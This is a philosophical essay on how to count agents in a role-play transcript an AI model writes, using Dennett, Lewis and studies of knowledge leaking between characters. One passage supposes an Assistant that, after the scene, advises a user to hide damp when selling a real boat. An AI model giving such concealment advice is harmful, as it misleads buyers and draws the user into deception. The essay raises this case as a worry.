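If Ben really overheard, the rest of his behaviour should change too. He should stop proposing sails, and he might wait to see whether his sister owns up. We should be more suspicious if the narrator mentions the open window only after the surveyor line. A storyteller can make it true in the story that Ben overheard, but an explanation added later to account for one line hasn't predicted anything, and adding a separate one for every slip only relabels the exceptions. The explanation becomes useful if Ben's later behaviour also fits what he overheard.

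### Characters that know too much

Ben might also have guessed, since plenty of old boats have a crack somewhere. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, subtracts the guesses by writing every scene in two versions that differ only in the hidden fact. In our case, Ana would find a crack in the hull in one version and rot in the mast in the other. A Ben who mentions a crack in both versions is guessing. The measure is

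net use = share of replies that name the scene's own hidden fact − share that name the other version's

In one of Zhang's scenes, two mechanics talk in Spanish about where they have hidden a mirror, which is in the warehouse. A character who knows no Spanish hears them, and a companion asks what they said. The model's input includes the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character knows. Other scenes contain English speech marked as inaudible to the character. Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 66.7 percentage points for speech in an unknown language and 72.2 for speech out of earshot. One character reported that the speakers were discussing an envelope, "but I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

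Most of the models had understood the scenes. When Zhang asked them, out of character, whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of the scenes. Net use was 68.4 points in the scenes where the models answered correctly. Hidden actions and private messages leaked similarly in a second set of scenes. In four models, the leaks also affected where characters chose to search. Moving the hidden object made characters 49 to 63 points more likely to choose its new place, though they had no way of knowing it was there. So a leaked fact can guide action as a belief does.

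Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked, with none scoring above 9 points in the main tests. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 35.8 in one of them. But whether a model leaked could depend on trivial features of the input. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information, Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points for unheard speech. So a model that keeps Ana's secret in one transcript may not keep it in another that sets out the scene differently.

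In the boat scene, an Assistant writes both siblings, and Zhang tested a similar case. When the models wrote the character's line as the scene's author, they leaked 76 and 81 points, only slightly less than the 82 and 87 they leaked when playing the character. Zhang suggests that fiction may be the cause, because novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what the characters fail to notice. The scenes were short and had a single hidden fact each, so we can't tell from them how often Ben would slip over two pages of argument. In Zhang's tests, replacing each inaccessible event in the input with whatever the character could still observe cut net use across four kinds of hidden event from 60.7 points to zero.

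### Who knows what in a conversation

Zhang's question about what the character understood was easy. Keeping track of who knows what is harder in longer conversations where people come and go. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 256 such conversations. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away the others learn that Linda's dog is a golden retriever. When asked what breed Kailey would think the dog is, a model that has read the whole conversation should answer that she doesn't know.

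The researchers asked several kinds of question about the same piece of information, such as who knows it and whether Kailey does, and gave credit only if every answer was right. People got full credit 87.5% of the time. GPT-4 got it at most 26.6% of the time, even when it reasoned step by step. When models listed who knew something, they included someone who didn't more often than they left out someone who did.

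Kim and colleagues also follow a rule from psychology that is useful for counting: a test should require the respondent to keep another's state of mind distinct from its own. If the narrator, Ana and Ben all know about the crack, we can't tell from a correct statement about Ben's belief whether the model has kept him separate from the others, so we need to look at things he doesn't know.

Models have improved since then, but the same weakness keeps appearing. *DIAMONDs* (Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and other models of its generation on planning meetings in which numbers change while someone is out of the room. For instance, Alex raises his order from 15 handouts to 20 while Chen is away. The models' accuracy was 80.0% on questions about the actual total, 55.1% on questions about what one participant would think it was, and 27.0% when that participant was wrong.

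*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asked newer models to write out what each person in a story believes, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. The best score was 61.63% on a measure that penalises both missing and invented beliefs. When the models only had to classify beliefs supplied to them, accuracy reached 85.95%. At both stages, the models had trouble deciding who had access to which information. People annotated only 21 stories to check the method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced the reference answers for the other 895, so the scores partly measure agreement with Claude.

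*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports 80.0% on FANToM for PDDL-MIND, a method that makes three model calls and includes a verification step. This appears to be an average over single questions, so we can't compare it with the 26.6%, for which every answer in a group had to be right.

All these tests measure how well a model tracks what characters know when it reads, but a model that does this well may still let knowledge leak between characters when it writes. *SimpleToM* (2024) found that models were much better at working out what a character knows than at using that knowledge to predict or judge what the character does. Zhang's models had the same trouble when they spoke for a character. Asking the model what Ben knows is therefore a poor substitute for reading his lines when we want to know whether he is separate from Ana in a transcript.

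### Do the voices run together?

The evidence on voice is more encouraging. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) used a simple classifier to identify which of 43 assigned personas had produced a piece of text. The classifier was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random guessing. But it worked from words and fragments of words, so it may have picked up on what a persona talked about rather than how it talked. For example, Ben would be easy to identify if only he ever mentioned the pump.

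*How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) matched 44 messages from a group discussion to the profiles of five personas. The method gave the right persona an average probability of 0.536, compared with 0.2 by chance. The speakers became more alike whenever a moderator asked them all the same question, then became more distinct again. The siblings could also become more alike when they both react to the yard manager's news about the fees, and we shouldn't conclude from such a page that they have merged.

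A writer can make characters' voices more distinct by giving detailed instructions about style. *Back in Style* (2026) measured how well personas could be told apart by style alone. The results were close to chance for personas described only by a general type, and more detailed style instructions raised them to a moderate level. If the user asks only for "a brother and sister", the siblings may well sound alike from the first line. It would be odd to call that bleed, since they never had distinct voices.

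### Where a shared goal comes from

When Ben starts arguing for a sale, the idea may have come from Ana or from the writer that both siblings share. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of generating a conversation with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, which are now old models. In the first, one model was given both characters' private goals and wrote the whole dialogue. In the second, each character had its own model, which was given only that character's information.

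Some of the conversations were between strangers trying to discover a mutual friend. On average, the single writer brought up the friend's name 13% of the way through, and the separate models did so at 39%. In one example, which shows the same kind of knowledge leak as Ben's, a party guest with a list of friends to choose from asks a stranger about Jacob after a little small talk, and Jacob is the mutual friend.

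In other conversations, the characters bargained over the price of something for sale. The single writer ended 94% of these with a deal, and the separate models 30%. Each of the single writer's lines drew on knowledge of what the other side would accept, which might explain some of the agreement but doesn't seem to explain all of it. When the researchers let separate models read each other's goals, the models did about as well as the single writer in the search for a friend, but in bargaining they were still significantly worse at getting what the characters wanted. A tendency to bring scenes to a friendly close may explain some of the remaining agreement.

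Keeling and Street mention a human version of this leakage in their Dungeons & Dragons example. They expect Callum to say that the Queen is not wholly separate from Roberta, who plays her, because of "spillover effects", such as the Queen having Roberta's sense of humour or responding to teasing much as Roberta would. If Roberta also played the Queen's gaoler, he and the Queen might laugh at the same jokes even though neither had influenced the other.

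A model's own tendencies also appear to leak into the characters it writes. *ANIMASK* (2026) replayed stories from fixed points to separate the influence of a character's assigned personality on its choices from the influence of the model. Where the two diverged, the model was more cautious, and on one choice in six its default prevailed where the character would have pressed harder. If a user describes Ana as ruthless, the model may therefore write her as a little less ruthless.

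We can test for spillover between the siblings by adding a harbour master who has hated the family for years. If he also becomes reasonable by the end of the page, the siblings probably didn't get their good manners from each other. We should then record the softening once, on the Assistant's list, as something that affects every character it plays. Two softened characters still count as two if only one of them wants to keep the boat. They would be hard to separate only if the softening were so strong that every character gave in to the same arguments.

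A character can also leak into the player. Suppose that after the scene the user asks for help selling a real boat, and the Assistant suggests keeping quiet about the damp. We can treat one such suggestion as an exception, but if the Assistant keeps giving advice like this, we should add concealment to its own aims. The count stays the same, but the user has more reason to worry about this leak than about any leak between Ana and Ben.

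### How a model looks up what someone believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined what happens inside models that answer questions about very simple stories. In one example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. As the model processes the story, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their marks to find the matching place in the story and retrieve the mark for "second drink". It then uses that mark to retrieve "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

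They tested this account by copying internal activity into the original story from a second one, in which Carla comes first and pours tea. When they copied the activity from a late stage of the calculation, the model's answer to the original question changed from "coffee" to "tea". When they copied it from a somewhat earlier stage, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This happened because the earlier activity stood for "the first drink", which is beer in the original story. They found both effects consistently across 80 cases.

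The researchers then added a sentence saying that Bob could see what Carla did. The model formed another mark for this relation and later used it to retrieve information about Carla when the question was about Bob. The case of Ben under the window may work similarly. After a sentence like "Ben could hear every word", the model would only need to let a later line of Ben's draw on what Ana said, without copying the crack into a file about Ben.

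So there may be no file about Ben. This would fit the emotion research that Keeling and Street cite, in which the representations did not by themselves follow one person over time.

The surveyor line may have come from a lookback that retrieved the crack without using the mark for which character knew about it, but this is a guess. Prakash and colleagues studied stories with two characters and used only cases that the model got right, and Zhang did not look inside the models that leaked.

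### An author's index cards

Even if researchers found two separate records inside a model, one of everything Ana believes and wants and one for Ben, that would not be enough to make them two agents. A novelist may keep an index card for each sibling and check the right one before writing each line, but nobody would count the siblings as extra minds. Nor are separate records needed to keep the characters' knowledge apart, since another novelist may keep all her notes in one chaotic notebook and still never let Ben know about the crack.

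An interpretationist would treat the records as evidence about situations that the transcript doesn't contain. If the records are separate, we can be more confident that a private phone call to Ana would not affect Ben. But this evidence can be misleading. Most of Zhang's models could correctly state what a character had no way of knowing, so they had some record of the limits of the character's knowledge, but their characters ignored those limits when they spoke. When the records and the behavior conflict in this way, an interpretationist goes by what the characters say and do.

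A representationalist, who thinks that a belief has to exist as a structure inside the system, would need the records to be there. If nothing in the model corresponded to Ben's view of the hull, Ben would have no beliefs of his own, however well he argued. Finding the records would still leave open whose beliefs they were. A structure that stands for "Ana thinks the hull is cracked" might be Ana's belief about the hull or the model's belief about Ana. The novelist's cards are clearly the novelist's, although they influence what Ana says. Two representationalists could therefore agree on every detail of the machinery and still disagree about whether it contains two believers or one believer with opinions about two people.

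Counting a model's modules is an equally poor way to count agents. *HyCoRA* (Yang, Lu et al., 2025) describes role-playing models that use a single added module for all roles, models that have a separate module for each role, and its own design, in which half of the module is shared and half belongs to the role. By this count, Ana and Ben would be one agent in the first kind of model, two in the second and presumably one and a half in the third, even if all three wrote the same scene. Separate modules might help to keep the siblings' voices and tempers distinct, but they would probably do little to keep Ben from knowing about the crack, because his module would still receive the text where the narrator mentions it.

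### When two characters become one

Enough leaks can make the siblings indistinguishable. By the last page, Ben knows what Ana knows, wants what she wants and says "and that's that". When we have the broker phone Ana while Ben is in the shed, he comes back already acting on the news. One list of beliefs and desires now predicts both of them, so on that page we should count a single pattern with two names, as we did with Pip and Col for the same reason.

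Whether the two earlier patterns survive depends on what is in the merged list. If it is nearly identical to Ana's old list, she has survived and now speaks under Ben's name as well as her own. If the merged pattern wants to turn the boat into a café and cares about nothing that either sibling cared about before, neither has survived. The case is harder if the merged pattern has Ana's worries about money, Ben's love of sailing and both sets of memories, and wants to charter the boat out to pay for its upkeep, because both siblings then seem to have a claim to have survived.

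The two siblings can't both be the same agent as the merged one. If they were, they would have been the same agent as each other on the first page, when they were quarrelling. Parfit considered the fusion of two people and did not think we had to decide which of them survived. Compatible desires could exist side by side in the resulting person. Where desires conflicted, the stronger would become weaker, or equal ones would cancel out. He concluded that what matters in survival can be a matter of degree. We can therefore say how much of each sibling has carried over without saying which of them is now talking.

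Lewis compared people to roads, and his comparison helps us reach a total. Where two roads run together for a stretch, someone who crosses there crosses one road, although there are two on the map. If one or both of the siblings survive in the merged pattern, the transcript contains two patterns, which coincide on the last page. If neither survives, it contains three, because we need a new list for the café.

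Characters can come to agree without merging. If Ana and Ben talk all evening and persuade each other to sell, they are still two patterns, even though the patterns match. Even a merger caused by bleed may be temporary. If the user asks for one more page, and in it the broker rings again and Ben comes in from the shed and asks who was on the phone, we again need separate lists of beliefs and desires for Ana and Ben.

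## Can two readers count differently and both be right?

Two careful readers could apply the same tests to the boat transcript and report different numbers. One of them may have made a mistake, but both could also be right. Dennett describes two observers, Jones and Brown, who see different patterns in the same data and bet on what comes next. Jones bets that the bars in one of the noisy pictures will continue, and he allows for mistakes. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones calls noise. His description is longer, but he expects to be wrong only 5% of the time, and he tells Jones that the simpler pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion, yet he is getting just as rich as Brown by making more bets with a sloppier system that takes less work per prediction.

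Suppose that Jones and Brown bet on each line of the boat story before it appears. Jones finds a single storyteller who wants to keep the quarrel going and keep the crack secret, so he expects each sibling to oppose whatever the other has just said. Brown finds two agents, Ana and Ben, and keeps a list of beliefs and desires for each. Suppose Jones gets 30 of 40 lines right and Brown gets 36. If every bet is for £1 at even odds, Jones makes £20 and Brown makes £32. But if Brown needs three minutes for each bet and Jones needs one, Jones can bet on three stories of this length in the two hours Brown spends on one, and at the same rate of success he makes £60.

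Each also wins some bets that the other loses. When Ben offers to sell if Ana finds a buyer by Friday, Brown wins because he expects her to agree at once and Jones doesn't. Jones wins when a wrong-number call interrupts Ana as she is about to confess.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Jones and Brown describe the story at different levels. Jones describes whoever is making up the quarrel, and Brown describes the people in it. Brown could add the storyteller to his lists and predict the phone calls too, so both claims can be true.

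Readers who agree on the level may still tolerate different amounts of error. On the first page, one reader may treat Ben as a habit of speaking up for the boat, even if that gets one line in five wrong. Another may want a list of his beliefs and desires that gets only one in ten wrong. More text usually brings the two readers closer to agreement, because the list only has to be stated once and keeps preventing mistakes. It won't help if the first reader objects that using the list takes too much work every time.

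Two readers may also want the count for different purposes. Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which a bird hunts insects one at a time while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. The bird needs to track individual insects, but for the anteater "ant" is a mass noun, like "soup". Similarly, a director casting the boat scene needs someone to say "Lovely boat, that", even though the passer-by is not a belief-desire pattern. A company investigating bad advice to the user may not need to count any of the characters.

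Finally, the text may not contain enough evidence to decide. If the story ends before something happens to Pip but not to Col, we can't tell whether the deckhands are two agents or one.

| Source of disagreement | Would more text remove it? | Would an intervention remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Level of description | No | No |
| Tolerance for error | Often, if the cost of another list is mainly in stating it | Sometimes, by producing lines that the rough description gets wrong |
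| Purpose | No | No |
| Undecided data | Often | Often, for example by sending Pip alone to the office |

Different starting assumptions about how many agents to expect also matter, but mostly when there is little text.

### Rabbits and temperatures

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that some disagreements about meaning would survive any amount of evidence. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) summarises Quine's claim that the word might apply to rabbits, to brief slices of a rabbit's life or to parts still attached to a rabbit, with little effect on which sentences we count as true. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which is right. Williams notes that other philosophers have offered counterexamples.

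This was partly a question about counting from the start. One rabbit has many attached parts, so whether the speaker is pointing at one gavagai or several depends on how the linguist translates "gavagai". The linguist can't settle the count by asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" without first translating the words for "same".

Donald Davidson accepted Quine's principle and, according to *Measuring the Mental*, extended it from the meanings of words to mental states in general by comparing interpretation with measurement. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius. The two numbers don't contradict each other or show that temperature isn't real. Davidson thought two interpretations of a person could differ in the same way.

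His comparison fits some disagreements about how many believers there are. Within the quarrel, we can convert "Ana wants to sell the boat" into "the Assistant is portraying a woman who wants to sell the boat", and do the same for everything else on the siblings' lists. Every prediction stays the same, but two agents have become one. As with the thermometers, the numbers conflict only if we leave out the scale. (The user's interruptions give us a reason to list the Assistant anyway, but they are outside the quarrel.)

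But no such conversion turns Jones's predictions into Brown's, since they bet differently. Dennett thinks two interpretations of one person can also differ in this way, and that Davidson's comparison therefore understates indeterminacy. He imagines Jones and Brown interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Brown seems to have understood her better. Dennett replies that Jones can put his failure down to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about her dinner order. If each of them is right in some of these disagreements, and neither can find a pattern in his errors that would improve his predictions, there may be nothing deeper to show which of them has described her real beliefs.

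Some interpretations are still hopeless. Dennett's example is that Ella thought the gun wasn't loaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, a fantasy that in turn had some other cause.

This argument doesn't require the two interpreters to agree on the number of people. Suppose Mr Doyle's notes to the siblings no longer divide neatly into pencil and ink. Jones thinks one man is keeping the siblings off balance, and Brown thinks two clerks are signing the same name. Each predicts 40 of 50 notes correctly, they miss different ones, and neither can learn anything from his misses. In a real boatyard we could go to the office and look, but in a story there is no office beyond what the text says about it. We could have the model continue the story a hundred times with Ana opening the office door, but she might find one clerk in 52 continuations and two in the other 48. That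 would be good evidence that the transcript had left the number open.

### Finding Karl's beliefs

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) tries to narrow the range of acceptable interpretations. He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He proposes six constraints on the answer.

The principle of charity tells us to credit Karl with the beliefs and desires that we would have had in his place, including the mistakes we would have made with his evidence. The rationalization principle requires that his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis's other four constraints involve language:

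- Karl and the people he talks to try to speak truthfully, and expect this of one another.
- A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes.
- His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Charity and rationalization together favour two agents in the boat scene. If we treat Ana and Ben as a single believer who has seen what both of them have seen, charity requires us to say that this believer knows about the crack. But then we can't find a good reason for the believer to propose a sail on Saturday.

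However, Lewis starts with one man and one body, so he knows whose behaviour he is explaining. In an unlabelled transcript, we have to work out which lines belong together while also working out the beliefs behind them. There are 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, ways to divide forty lines between at most two speakers. Lewis says his all-knowing interpreter can try every complete solution if the problem can't be solved step by step, but human readers can't do that, so speaker names help them.

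Lewis accepts that there may be no single best interpretation when none satisfies every constraint perfectly and several compromises do about equally well. He suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. But he refuses to believe that two quite different interpretations could both be perfect. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude only that we had not found all the constraints. He and Dennett could agree about Doyle, since both readings get some of the notes wrong.

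In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) came to think that we should interpret Karl by whatever scheme works best for his kind, as we read a faulty calculator's memory by the scheme that fits the model in general. This adds another uncertainty, because it may not be clear which kind to use. If Ben is a human being, his remark about getting "that crack" past a surveyor suggests that he has somehow learned about it. If he is a character written by a language model, the remark may be a slip to which his kind is prone. In the version where both siblings want the best price, the choice of kind affects whether we need one list or two from that line on.

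Lewis says that when several schemes tie, we can keep only what they all agree on or, more daringly, accept everything that any of them attributes to Karl. Only the cautious policy seems to work for numbers. We can say that at least one clerk and at most two wrote Doyle's notes, but we can't say both that exactly one did and that exactly two did.

### One what?

The mathematician and philosopher Gottlob Frege pointed out in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) that we can't count a thing without saying what kind of unit we are counting. If someone hands us a pile of playing cards and asks for the number, we need to know whether to count cards or complete packs, though the pile is the same either way.

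*Many, but almost one* (Lewis 1999) gives a similar example. Monday's and Tuesday's editions of the Melbourne *Age* are the same newspaper but different issues, and two copies of Monday's edition are the same issue but different copies. Likewise, if the user regenerates the boat scene and Ana appears in both versions, we may have one character by name and two belief-desire patterns, one in each transcript.

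Choosing "belief-desire pattern" as the unit does not settle the count when one pattern is nested in another. Lewis describes drawing a square with both diagonals. He says there are four triangles, and a listener objects that there are eight, because each pair of neighbouring small triangles makes a large one. Lewis replies that he was counting triangles that don't overlap. More exactly, his four triangles don't overlap one another, and every triangle in the figure overlaps at least one of them.

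Lewis's rule still allows other answers. The two large triangles on either side of one diagonal don't overlap, and every triangle overlaps one of them, so the rule also gives two. One large triangle and the two small ones outside it make three. To get four as the only answer, Lewis must also say that he wants the smallest triangles.

The boat transcript has the same difficulty if we say that patterns overlap when they explain the same lines. We can count two agents, the user and the Assistant, or three, the user, Ana and Ben. If we count all four, we count the siblings' lines twice, because the Assistant writes them. For example, the line in which Ana steers Ben away from the pump counts both as something she does and as something the Assistant writes. This is harmless if we show that Ana and Ben are nested within the Assistant, but we shouldn't treat that line as independent evidence for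 two agents.

### A thousand Anas

Lewis's main problem in the same paper concerns Tibbles, a cat who is shedding 1,000 hairs. Each hair is so loose that it is neither clearly part of her nor clearly not. One candidate for Tibbles includes all the hairs, and for each hair there is another candidate that leaves out only that one. That makes 1,001 equally good candidates.

Ana's list of beliefs and desires also has doubtful entries. She may trust the broker, and she may slightly resent her father. If ten such attitudes are doubtful, we can write 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different lists, but nobody would want to count each list as a separate Ana.

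Lewis gives two solutions, which he thinks work best together. The first is that only one candidate is a cat, although we have never decided which. However we decided, there would be exactly one cat, so we can truthfully say that there is one. The second is that all the candidates are cats, but they share almost all their parts, so we can count them as one for most purposes.

The first solution also works when the candidates differ by more than a few hairs. Lewis's example is Fred's house, which may or may not include the attached garage, but Fred has one house either way. We can treat the plain narrator of the boat scene like the garage. We may disagree about whether "the Assistant" includes the narrating voice, but there is one Assistant on either reading.

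The second solution needs more care, because Ana and Ben also share nearly all their beliefs, such as that the boat exists, that they are siblings and that Saturday comes after Friday. By overlap alone, they would be almost one agent. *Almost One, Overlap and Function* (2015) argues that we should look at overlap in function rather than in parts, which suits belief-desire patterns much better. Two lists for Ana that disagree about her father predict nearly the same lines, so they have nearly the same function. Ben's list differs from hers on whether the hull is cracked, and because of that one difference, we would predict that he goes towards the pump and she goes away from it.

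### Is it a count of anything real?

If the number of agents depends on a reader's level, tolerance and purpose, it may seem to be a fact about the reader. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* discusses a version of this objection that Williams raised against Dennett. If what Ana believes depends on an interpreter's interests and beliefs, then what the interpreter believes presumably depends on another interpreter's, and so on in circles. Counting would have the same problem, because we would need one reader to count the agents in the boatyard and another to decide whether Jones and Brown were one reader or two.

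In reply, the paper argues that an interpretation should not depend on a particular interpreter's interests. Someone interpreting a lion should be sensitive to what matters to the lion. Likewise, Ana still counts as an agent in her story even if the reader has no interest in boats. A reader's purpose affects which agents they bother to list, so this answers the part of the objection about purposes, but it doesn't tell us what tolerance to use.

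Dennett holds that the reader chooses among patterns but doesn't create them. Jones and Brown can both make money only because the data contain both regularities, and a third person who adopted Jones's method would win and lose the same bets. Dennett compares this to sailing off the coast of Maine, where a nautical chart works better than a road map of Kansas because it shows the hazards. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes him as saying that "when and why there is no fact of the matter" is itself an objective fact. The 52 and 48 continuations of Doyle's story would be facts of that kind.

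A drawback of this answer is that we may have to accept two conflicting counts as equally real, even when a lot depends on the number. Dennett's test also counts a great many patterns as real, because a description only has to be shorter than the bit map. By this test alone, the early and late Anas are real patterns, since the description that included them took 24.2 bits instead of 40, even though combining them gives a shorter description.

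The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross set a stricter standard in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They hold that a real pattern must support predictions beyond the data in which we found it, and that we must lose some information about the world if we ignore it. The early and late Anas fail this standard because we lose no information by treating them as one Ana.

Ana may not count as a separate agent on this account. If she is nested in the Assistant as the Queen is in Roberta, we could ignore her list without losing any information, leaving only the user and the Assistant. Ladyman and Ross can reply that what exists depends on scale. One of them explains in IAI's *Coding the Universe* that there are no tables at the scale of atoms and no atoms at the scale of the cosmos, but that this makes neither less real. Ana might likewise be real at the scale of a scene and absent at the scale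 of single tokens. But then the number of agents again depends on a scale that somebody has to state. Ladyman and Ross also treat talk of self-standing individuals as a useful instrument, so their account offers little help to someone who wants to know how many individuals there ultimately are.

### How to report a count

A reader can avoid most of these misunderstandings by stating the span of text, the level, the criterion for counting an agent and the tolerance for error along with the count. Jones and Brown might report their counts in the following format, which is our own suggestion.

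| | Jones | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Span | The two pages of the quarrel | The two pages of the quarrel |
| Level | Whoever is telling the story | Characters in the story |
| Criterion | One stable set of aims predicts the lines better than a description without aims | The same, and each character's lines are best predicted from its own list |
| Tolerance | One line in four wrong | One line in ten wrong |
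| Count | One: the storyteller | Two: Ana and Ben |

These reports are compatible, and each reader can check the other's. Brown could show that Jones was wrong at Jones's own level by finding a page where predictions based on the storyteller's supposed aims are wrong for half the lines, but not by pointing to Ana.

If the first four rows match and the counts still differ, the readers should look for a mistake or try an intervention. For Doyle's notes, they may find neither a mistake nor an intervention that settles the count. They should then write "one or two clerks" in the last row, and add that a hundred continuations divided almost evenly.
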